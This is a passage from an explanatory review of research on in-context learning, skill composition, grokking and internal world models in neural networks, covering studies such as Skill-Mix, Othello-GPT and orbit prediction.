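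Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a fairly short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers disabled these heads in small models, much of this ability disappeared. For large models, their evidence was mainly that the two changes happened together.

Exact copying can't explain much of what few-shot prompts achieve. If the prompt gives the French for "bread" and "milk", the answer for "cheese" isn't there to copy. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads match items that are similar rather than identical. In larger models, they found induction heads that also took part in translation and abstract pattern matching.

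The linear attention formula helps show how copying and rule-fitting may be related. Suppose every token has its own vector, and xᵢ·x is 1 when two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. With an η of 1, the sum η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) returns whatever followed the earlier copy of x, as an induction head does. If similar tokens have similar vectors instead, the formula blends what followed each of them. Von Oswald and colleagues also suggest that induction heads could be a special case of learning by gradient descent.

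Neither account can be complete, because networks without attention also learn from examples. In Xie and colleagues' artificial language, an older type of network called an LSTM did better than the transformers. With one vocabulary, it got 96 percent of answers right, while a transformer with four times as many parameters got 85 percent. Some of the small models that learned reversed labels in the 2025 study also carried information forward without attention, although models with attention gained the most from more examples.

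### How many tasks must a model practise on?

Xie and colleagues' models failed on new tasks, while Garg and colleagues' models solved them. The experiments differ in many ways, most notably in the variety of training tasks. Xie and colleagues trained their models on five concepts, whereas Garg and colleagues used a new function in almost every training prompt.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied this number by training transformers on linear functions drawn from fixed lists of different lengths. When the list was short, the models behaved as if only the functions on it could occur. Suppose a model was trained only on multiplying by 1 and by 5, and its prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4). Multiplying by 1 fits these examples better than multiplying by 5, so the model predicts about 3 for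 an input of 3, instead of the correct 6.

Once the list passed a certain length, the models began to solve functions that were not on it, nearly as well as a standard statistical method that assumes any weights are possible. This is surprising because the list was still finite, and a model that remembered every function on it would have had a lower training loss. The trained models instead behaved as if they had learned a general method.

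In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), Yue Lu of Harvard University and colleagues showed mathematically why such a threshold can exist. They calculated the error of a simplified attention model in the limit of very large problems. They found that as the number of training tasks grows, the model shifts sharply from memorizing those tasks to being able to learn new ones. The calculation is exact, but it covers only linear attention and linear functions.

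The threshold also shows that the recognition account can explain more new tasks than it first seems to. A Bayesian learner that considers every possible multiplier can infer that the answer is 2.37 times the input, even if it has never encountered that multiplier. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes experiments in which transformers behaved like Bayesian predictors and also handled new classes of function. The new task only has to belong to a family that the model has learned to consider.

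This is difficult to apply to language models. Web text contains an enormous variety of tasks, which may be why models trained on it can learn from prompts at all. But the text isn't divided into tasks that researchers could count, and a model might have passed the threshold for translation or classification but not for other kinds of problems.

### A task stored in a single vector

Researchers can also look for the task inside the model. In 2023, two groups independently found that a model's internal activity at one point in a few-shot prompt can replace the examples. They recorded this activity as a vector just before the model answered, then inserted the vector while the model processed a new question with no examples. If the original prompt had asked for antonyms, the model now gave an antonym.

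In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how these vectors develop in three of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt listed questions marked "Q:" and answers marked "A:", and the researchers took the vector from the colon before the final answer. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, vectors from prompts with more examples worked better. The models had therefore combined evidence from many examples into one vector, as the recognition account predicts.

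Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with other tokens, such as the "Q" and the line break before the "A", and found that most did little to restore the task. So the vectors did not build up steadily as the model read. Yet a simple classifier could identify which of the 14 tasks the model was doing from its activity at almost any token. A model can evidently encode the task's identity throughout the prompt, but form the representation that lets it carry out the task only when it has to answer.

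Two tasks did not fit the pattern, counting the colours in a list of three words and counting the fruits. The models got much better at both with more examples, but even after 32 examples, the vector restored less than half of the accuracy they reached. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require the model to track intermediate results, which a single vector doesn't capture. They also found that when a task had several independent parts, the vector's influence faded from one part to the next.

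These results show that a model can form a compact representation of a task, but they don't show whether the task was new to it. Antonyms, capitals and translations are common in web text, so the vector may only be selecting a skill the model already had.

### Tasks unlike any in the training data

Kossen and colleagues created a new task from private messages between two of the paper's authors. The messages had never been public, so no training data could have linked either person's private style to a name. The prompt gave example messages labeled with the writer's name, and the model had to identify who had written another one. All but one of the models did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

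This is good evidence that models learn something from the labels that they could not have known before. But guessing who wrote a text is a familiar kind of task, and the model had presumably learned from other writing which features distinguish people's styles. Recognition can explain how the model identifies the kind of task, but the model must still learn from the prompt which style belongs to whom. It could do that by fitting a rule to features of the messages, or by finding earlier messages that resemble the new one and copying their label.

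Lu and colleagues removed another source of familiarity by replacing meaningful labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models did almost as well as before, while small ones lost much more accuracy. In one test, models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and only the largest version of PaLM did well with these labels. Sufficiently large models could also learn a linear rule for sorting inputs into "foo" and "bar", a task much closer to Garg and colleagues' experiments than to ordinary text. This suggests that some language models can fit simple numerical rules in context, but it doesn't show that they do so by gradient descent.

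Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in its smallest version. But it made all three versions worse at following reversed labels. None of them scored below chance against the correct labels, as a model that followed the reversed ones would. A chatbot may therefore learn unfamiliar labels readily but be less likely to follow examples that contradict what it learned in training.

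The evidence is weaker for tasks that differ from the training data in more than their labels. The correct Python programs from the models trained on pre-1931 text were so simple that copying with approximate matching could have produced most of them. The results for linear functions don't imply that a model could learn to program from a few examples.

The limited information in a prompt also sets a limit on performance that no improvement in the model can remove. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, illustrate this with patients who report their pain on a ten-point scale. Two patients whose pain is at 61 and 68 percent of the maximum both report a 7, so a system that has only this number must give them the same treatment, even if they need different ones. Mguni and colleagues prove that when the tasks in a family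 are too varied for the prompt to distinguish between them, some error remains however large the model is and however much data it trains on.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit both the rule "double the input" and the rule "raise 2 to the power of the input". For an input of 3, the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 8. A model can choose between them only based on which one its training made more probable. The less a task resembles the training data, the more examples the prompt must contain to rule out the familiar alternatives.

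## Can next-word prediction produce new combinations of skills?

Training data can cover every skill a task needs without including the task itself. In a case like Barak's, a model could solve an algebra problem in French by combining its French with algebra it learned in English. If models can combine skills this way, they could do many tasks they were never trained for, with no further learning.

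Training text could never cover every combination of skills. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five skills from a list of 1,000. If each set took 50 tokens to demonstrate, demonstrating them all would take about 400 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many as PaLM was trained on. So a model that could handle most sets of five would have to handle many it had never seen. But this count doesn't show that any model can do this, since a model might fail at every combination missing from its training data.

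### From a falling loss to combined skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) try to derive the ability to combine skills from the way the loss falls as models grow. They imagine all text cut into pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a piece requires k skills, chosen at random. Drawing a line from each piece to every skill it requires produces a random graph. The theory doesn't need a list of the skills or an account of how a reader combines them.

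To measure understanding, Arora and Goyal add multiple-choice questions to the text. One example is a question about who "they" refers to in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers know that the councilmen feared violence. A model that gives "councilmen" and "demonstrators" equal probability has a loss of about 0.69 on this question, and a better model could remove all of it. Loss that a better model could remove is called excess loss. Most of a language model's loss can't be removed, because people can continue a text in many ways and no model could predict for certain which one the writer chose. Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on their questions closely tracks the excess loss in ordinary next-token prediction. They also assume that the scaling laws hold, including the finding that excess loss roughly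 halves when the model and its training data both become ten times larger.

A model with a lower average loss misunderstands fewer pieces, but those pieces might all require the same few skills. The random graph limits this concentration, because chance rarely gives a piece most of its skills from the same small group. Suppose that a model misunderstands 10 percent of the pieces, and that each piece requires eight skills. If the errors were spread evenly, any fifth of the skills would have a fifth of the lines from the misunderstood pieces. Arora and Goyal's theorem implies that no fifth can have more than about 61 percent of them. So for at least 80 percent of the skills, the model misunderstands at most 31 percent of the pieces that require them. With 16 skills per piece, the 31 percent limit falls to 24 percent.

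To get from single skills to pairs, Arora and Goyal join the pieces two at a time. If the excess loss has halved, a double piece contains as much error on average as a single piece did before. Each double piece also requires 2k random skills, which we can treat as k random pairs. Applying the same theorem to pairs gives the larger model the same guarantee for most pairs that the smaller model had for most single skills. Another tenfold increase in scale extends the guarantee to sets of four, and a third extends it to sets of eight. In Arora and Goyal's example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at most of them individually. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most sets of eight. There are more than 10²⁷ such sets, so the model could have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training.

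This conclusion rests largely on the assumption that the scaling laws hold. A model's loss on new text can keep falling only if the model can handle combinations of skills it has not seen, and the theory doesn't explain why training produces such a model. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarize behaviour without fully explaining what causes it.

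The assumption that text mixes skills at random is also doubtful, since recipes, for example, seldom require knowledge of contract law. Arora and Goyal allow for separate kinds of text, such as news and science, each with its own mixture of skills, but they then can't predict how fast the loss will fall within each kind. They also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only text from the same source as the training data, and that a model may never learn some combinations. The guarantee can apply to algebra problems in French even if the model saw none in training, but only if the source sometimes produces them.

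The number of separate skills is also unclear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites a statistical analysis in which three underlying abilities explained the differences between 29 models' scores, and another that identified eight abilities across 60 models. If a few broad abilities account for most of what models can do, the trillions of combinations may be much less varied than they would be if each skill were separate.

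### Asking for several skills at once

Arora and Goyal helped design *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a test of whether real models can combine skills. It used 101 skills that have an entry or listing on Wikipedia, such as metaphor, red herring and simple physical reasoning, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. For each question, a program picked a topic and k skills at random, and the model had to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, using all k skills.

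In one example, GPT-4 had to write up to three sentences about duelling, using a metaphor, a self-serving bias, everyday physics and an argument from what is usually true. Its duellist calls the fight a "dance with steel" and says that his victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground. He claims to be nimble, like most duellists of his reputation, and says that only uneven ground could make him lose. GPT-4 first used four sentences, but corrected this when asked to check its answer. When Yu and colleagues tried four-skill questions themselves, they took more than seven minutes per question on average.

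Each model had three attempts at each combination, and its best attempt counted. GPT-4 graded the answers. In a stricter version of the test, the researchers left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the passage mentioned it by name. These are the percentages of combinations for which each model got full marks:

| Skills requested | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, stricter version |
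|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 53 | 94 | 95 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 68 | 66 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 52 | 48 |
| 5 | not tested | 4 | 36 | 12 |
| 6 | not tested | not tested | 29 | 8 |

To show that some of GPT-4's combinations were new, Yu and colleagues estimated how many the training text could contain. In a large public collection of web text, they found that a skill on their stricter list appears in at most 1.44 percent of sentences on average, and a topic in at most 0.22 percent. The collection has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of appearances of a given combination of five skills and a topic is at most

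0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

The text can therefore contain at most about 7 percent of the combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent, so even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations. For six skills, the text can contain only about 0.1 percent of the combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8 percent.

The argument is weakest in assuming that skills occur independently of one another, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. A guide to rhetoric might use a dozen of these devices on one page, and collections of such pages would make some combinations much more common than the formula predicts. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and if the data were twice the size of the public collection, the argument for five skills would fail, though the one for six would still hold by a wide margin.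 The percentages also come from few cases. The stricter results appear to cover a subset of the original 100 combinations. For six skills, that would leave about a third, so 8 percent would mean two or three successes.

In a small check, GPT-4's grades differed from the average of five human graders by about as much as the humans differed from each other, so using GPT-4 to grade its own work is less of a problem than it might seem. But Yu and colleagues noticed that models were somewhat generous when grading models from their own family.

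Skill-Mix is good evidence that GPT-4 could satisfy several familiar requirements at once, probably in combinations it had not seen. But those requirements, such as using a metaphor and a red herring, don't have to be met one after the other. In many other tasks, each step depends on the result of the last. For example, an arithmetic error in the first line of a calculation makes the lines that depend on it wrong.

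### Skills learned one at a time

Skill-Mix starts from skills that a model already has. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an account of how models acquire them. In this account, knowledge comes in indivisible units, such as facts or procedures, each of which a model has either learned or not, and models learn the most frequently useful units first. The share of predictions that a unit helps with falls as a power law, in proportion to 1/k^(1+α) for the kth unit, where α is a positive constant.

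If α is 1, the first unit helps with 61 percent of predictions, the second with 15 percent and the hundredth with 0.006 percent. Assume for simplicity that every unit lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps. Learning the hundredth unit might then take a model from failing at a task to doing it well, while removing only 0.006 percent of the loss that training can remove. This step would be too small to notice in the average loss. Michaud and colleagues showed that many such steps add up to the smooth curve described by scaling laws.

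They tested the idea by training small networks on 500 invented tasks. In each task, the network had to say whether three particular positions in a string of 100 ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. Task frequencies followed a power law, so some tasks were much more common than others. As the networks or the training data grew, the average loss fell smoothly, but the networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure. Because they built that structure into the data, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary text has it.

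The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one size, but for most it fell at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions depend on several units, or that learning is gradual and there are no units. Michaud and colleagues say that the existence of units is probably their riskiest assumption.

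They also tried to find the units by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which changes to the smallest model's parameters would improve each prediction. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is consistent with the theory but also with quite different exponents.

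This account explains how a model could learn a skill that nobody chose to train, as long as the skill helps to predict a small share of the text. It also suggests that developers could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it is useful. But it treats the units as independent, and in the version about data, a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each one. It gives no reason to expect a model to use two units together if the training text never required both at once.

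### Learning 100,000 tasks from 86

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks made of T successive steps, each of which uses one of D operations. If D is 10 and T is 5, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible tasks. But there are only 50 things to learn, because each of the five steps has ten available operations.

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that there is a learning method that can handle a new task from the family with a probability of at least 98 percent, if it has trained on a random sample of

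D × ln(100 × D × T)

tasks. In the example, this is 10 × ln 5,000, or about 85.2, so 86 tasks are enough. Ten carefully chosen tasks could cover all 50 operations, since each task could use a new operation at every step. A random sample has to be larger because it contains repeats. The chance that 86 random tasks never use a particular operation at a particular step is 0.9⁸⁶, or about 1 in 8,600, and the chance that any of the 50 is missing is at most 0.6 percent. Once the learner knows all 50, it only has to work out from examples of the new task which operation each step uses.

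The theorem assumes an ideal learner that has unlimited examples of each training task, knows how the tasks divide into steps, and sees the result of every step. A transformer trained to predict tokens might not behave like this learner, so Abedsoltan and colleagues tested some transformers.

Their main task was like the one Michaud and colleagues used, except that the network had to work out the secret places from examples in its prompt. If the string is 10110 and the secret places are the first, third and fourth, the answer is 1 because those places hold an odd number of ones. Without intermediate steps, transformers did only slightly better than chance on new sets of places, however many sets they had trained on. They did far better when the examples showed the running result after each place (here 1, 0, 1). With strings of 15 digits and seven secret places, transformers trained this way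 on 122 sets were more than 95 percent accurate on over 6,000 others.

Writing out the steps matters because it turns each set of places into a chain of operations, most of which the network has already been trained on in other chains. Otherwise, the network must learn each set separately, as a single operation.

The choice of training tasks also mattered. In a version with ten-digit strings and three secret places, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed from training every task that used both the fourth and sixth digits. The network still got 96.2 percent of these tasks right. When they instead removed every task in which the fifth digit was the second secret place, accuracy on those tasks was only 45.6 percent, about the same as guessing. The network had used the fifth digit at other steps in training, but that didn't carry over to the second step.

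The algebra problem in French resembles the first case, because the model was trained on French and algebra separately. If it can understand the question, solve the problem and write the answer as separate steps, it may not need training examples that combine the two. But it could still fail, as in the second case, if it has learned to do algebra only when the question is in English. Researchers have found that models represent English and French in similar ways internally, which suggests that this is less of an obstacle for large models.

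Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained transformers to translate a word through a chain of languages, for example from "butterfly" to the French "papillon" and then to the German "Schmetterling". Training on a few hundred tasks was enough for the models to generalize to about a million. But the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, much faster than the theorem predicts. They suggest this is because errors accumulate from step to step, which the theorem doesn't account for because it assumes unlimited examples.

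### Why longer problems can still defeat a model

Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models multiplied short numbers well but failed as the numbers grew longer, even after fine-tuning on many shorter problems. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method takes 16 single-digit products, followed by the additions. Small chances of error at each step add up, as they do over the tokens of a long answer.

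Dziri and colleagues argued that the models failed partly because errors accumulated, and partly because the models often matched parts of a calculation to ones they had seen in training instead of applying a general procedure. Later models that reason at length may do much better than these models from 2023, but when any model succeeds on problems like its training data, the question is still whether it applied a general procedure.

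*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model might learn the wrong procedure. It compares two ways of solving a problem. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes its steps in one growing text and can see all of it. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem, sees only that text while it works, and passes only the answer back.

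One of their examples is to double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit at each step. The results are 4, 6 and 7. If every training problem ended by adding 0, the final answer would always equal the result before it, and a model with access to all the earlier steps could get full marks by copying that result. A model that learned this shortcut would answer 6 instead of 7 in the example. A recursive model working on the final addition is given only the two numbers and the instruction to add them, so it can't copy a result from elsewhere in the calculation.

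The shortcut works on new problems from the same source as the training problems. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought models needed more examples than recursive ones but eventually caught up. But on problems modestly longer than those in training, the chain-of-thought models failed badly, while the recursive models stayed accurate on much longer ones. Yang and colleagues also prove that a model can be perfect on complete solutions from the training source and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone.

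This result weakens the case that a preference for simple solutions will help a model generalize beyond its training data. In Yang and colleagues' theory, the learner chooses the shortest rule that fits the training examples. Copying a number is simpler than adding, so the learner copies even though it could have represented the correct rule. Real training only roughly resembles this ideal learner. The result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments in which written steps succeeded, because Abedsoltan and colleagues tested new tasks with the same number of steps as the training tasks.

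### Does reinforcement learning add new skills?

Reinforcement learning may encourage a model to combine its skills, because it can reward a correct final answer however the model reached it. But Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly makes existing skills more reliable. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them.

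An invented example shows how this can happen. A model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance on one to 60 percent and lowers its chance on the other to zero, so its average success with one attempt rises from 2 to 30 percent. With 100 attempts, though, the original model has an 87 percent chance of solving each problem. The trained model will almost certainly solve the first problem but never the second, so its average is about 50 percent.

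Yuan and colleagues came to a different conclusion the same year, using invented functions that change strings of letters. Their model first learned the functions individually. Reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another then made it better at chains longer than any it had practised. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not have this effect. They concluded that a model can learn new skills through reinforcement learning by combining old ones, if the training problems require it.

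A new skill is hard to distinguish from a more reliable old one when a task requires a long chain of steps. A model that gets each of eight steps right 30 percent of the time will complete the chain about once in 15,000 attempts, so 100 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its success on each step to 90 percent, it will complete the chain 43 percent of the time. The model can now do a task it almost never managed before, though it has only become more reliable at each step. Greater reliability at each step can't fully explain Yuan and colleagues' result, however, because practising single functions should then have helped too. Their model seems to have learned something about chaining itself, such as how to keep track of one function's result while applying the next.

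## What has been learned by looking inside trained models?

Test scores alone can't show whether a model applied a general procedure or many narrow ones, so interpretability researchers study the computations inside trained networks. They have worked out almost all of the method that one small network uses for arithmetic, and part of how another predicts moves in a board game. A third network predicts the orbits of planets accurately enough to suggest that it learned the underlying physical law, but researchers found that it had not.

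### Learning to add, long after memorizing the answers

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI wanted to know how many sums a language model must be trained on before it can add any two numbers. At first their models only memorized the sums in the training data. According to MIT Technology Review, they then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and found that the models could solve new sums.

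*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this delayed generalization its name and studied it on small tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, where counting starts again from zero after 96. (Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which counts as 1.) A network with about 400,000 parameters was trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Each number was a separate symbol, so the data's format didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4. The network solved nearly all of the training problems within 1,000 training steps. It showed little sign of solving the others until 100,000 steps, and needed almost a million to get nearly all of them right.

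Networks took longer to generalize when they had less data. In one task, when the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the problems, removing another 1 percent of the data typically lengthened training by 40 to 50 percent. Networks did not learn some patterns in the time allowed. For the formula x³ + xy² + y, they only memorized the training examples, even when trained on as much as 95 percent of the table.

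### A network that adds by turning around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network converted each number to a position on a circle, added the two angles, and converted the result back to a number.

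A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 300 and 150 degrees, the cosine of the sum is 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0, and the sine is (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 on the clock, the correct time five hours after 10 o'clock.

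The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. On the clock, 3 scores 1, but the neighbouring answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. Repeating the calculation with a different angle for each hour, such as 150 degrees, makes the correct answer stand out more:

| Possible answer | Score with 30° per hour | Score with 150° per hour | Total |
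|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Nanda and colleagues' network used five such angles. When they removed the parts of its output that depended on these five, its performance fell to chance. When they instead removed everything that depended on other angles, its performance improved slightly. Replacing the network's scores with a sum of five cosine terms also lowered the loss, so this short formula performed better than the network itself. Krakauer and colleagues require this kind of simpler, predictive description before they will call an ability emergent in the physicists' sense.

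The experimenters explicitly trained this network to add. Its use of trigonometry to do so was surprising, because training rewarded only correct answers, whatever the method.

Once they knew the network's final method, Nanda and colleagues checked how much of it was present in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured the loss when the network used only the five angles. This loss falls as the method forms. They also measured the loss on the training problems with the five angles removed, and this loss rises as the network comes to depend on them.

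| Passes through the training data | Change inside the network | Performance on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorized the training problems | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric method formed gradually | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers faded | Rose suddenly to nearly 100% |

The method had been forming for thousands of passes before the test score rose. The jump came when weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all the parameters, removed the memorized answers. Researchers could not have used these measurements to see the jump coming, because calculating them requires knowing how the finished network works. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

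### Why the improvement comes so late

In 2024 Lauro Langosco, a Cambridge researcher, told MIT Technology Review that he saw no consensus about what happens in grokking. He and his colleagues had argued that grokking and double descent were the same phenomenon.

Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that memorizing and generalizing solutions compete within the network, an account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller parameters. Suppose that memorizing takes one unit of parameter size per training problem, while a general method takes 2,000 units however many problems there are. Weight decay then favours memorizing for 1,000 problems and the general method for 4,000. Even with 4,000 problems, the network memorizes first because individual answers are quicker to learn. On this account, a network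 that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if training continues on few enough problems. Varma and colleagues predicted this before they observed it, which is better evidence for the account than if they had explained the result afterwards.

A related explanation is the size of the parameters at the start of training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found in *Omnigrok* that the training loss is low whenever the parameters are large enough, but the test loss is low only when they are of intermediate size. A network that starts with very large parameters can therefore fit its training data almost immediately but generalize much later, once its parameters have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic.

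Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, never generalized without weight decay or some other restraint on training. Another group has suggested that a quirk of the training algorithm can have a similar effect.

Researchers have ruled out some narrower causes of grokking. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), they have observed it in other networks besides transformers, though some had suspected that only transformers grok. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui report finding it even in linear regression and suggest that it could occur in any model whose training weighs errors against complexity.

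More recently, researchers have looked for signs of such changes in the shape of the loss around the current parameters. In 2025, Hoogland and colleagues tracked an estimate of how freely a transformer's parameters could vary without raising the loss much. The estimate changed direction at about the times known structures formed inside the network. But Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have matched such signals to events only after training and have not yet used them to predict a transition.

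They also caution that nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over to pretraining. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on fewer than 4,000 examples thousands of times, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text only once. Hidden progress does seem to occur elsewhere, however. Zucchet and colleagues reported in 2025 that the attention patterns used to recall facts formed while performance was flat, shortly before recall improved.

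### A game board inside a move predictor

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A person works out which moves are legal by looking at the colours of the discs. A list of past moves doesn't give these colours directly, because a disc can change colour many times.

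*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained only on such lists. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. The version that later researchers studied most was trained mostly on random legal moves, so it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

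Researchers trained a probe, a small separate program, and found that it could recover the state of each square from the network's internal activity. But a probe may find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activity to represent a different board. Suppose a row holds an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can play in the empty square and trap the white disc. If an edit turns that disc black inside the network, the move should no longer be legal along that row. The network's predictions changed to match the edited board, which is good evidence that it used this information to choose moves.

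A probe's results also depend on how researchers describe the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a very simple probe worked well when it labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. This description makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, because the network can use the same calculation on every turn.

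In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal representations to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 percent accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence that the models learn the board.

It is less clear how the models work out the board. In 2024 a group of researchers posted an analysis arguing that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that each work in certain situations. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to a particular square and already has a disc two squares to the right, the disc between them now belongs to that player. Hundreds of these rules could together produce a nearly correct board without a general procedure for updating it. Probing and editing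 can't distinguish such a set of rules from a general procedure, because in either case the model contains a board that can be read and changed.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled lists of moves. Different orders of the same moves can lead to the same board, so a network that generalizes from the board should give those lists the same label. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored the results from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1.

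A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and an untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71. The trained one was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84, and was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another type of network to draw the whole board, it often got the discs wrong but the set of legal moves right. This fits the training objective, which requires a network to identify the legal moves but not every disc.

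The same study also contains evidence that these networks had learned something general about the board. After further training to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from scratch. So its knowledge of the board helped with some new tasks, although it didn't generalize from the board in the way the random-label test requires.

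Kilov argues that human experts may also rely on many specific patterns. In one study he cites, expert blindfold chess players lost track of the pieces when the moves were random.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the path of each planet as an ellipse, with the sun at one of the two points that define its shape. This let astronomers predict where the planets would go, but it didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the planet and the sun:

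F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. The law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same advance from Kepler to Newton. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

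If the network had made these predictions by working out forces, it should need very little training to report them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces the predictions. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

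F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all.

Missing information doesn't seem to explain the network's failure. Newton's formula requires a planet's mass, which can't be worked out from a list of positions because it has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. But in the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. In the larger test, they supplied two true force values from each orbit, so the network could have inferred the rest from the change in distance. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again didn't recover Newton's law. For comparison, they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar training cases, and the same search found Newton's law from its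 predictions in all five samples.

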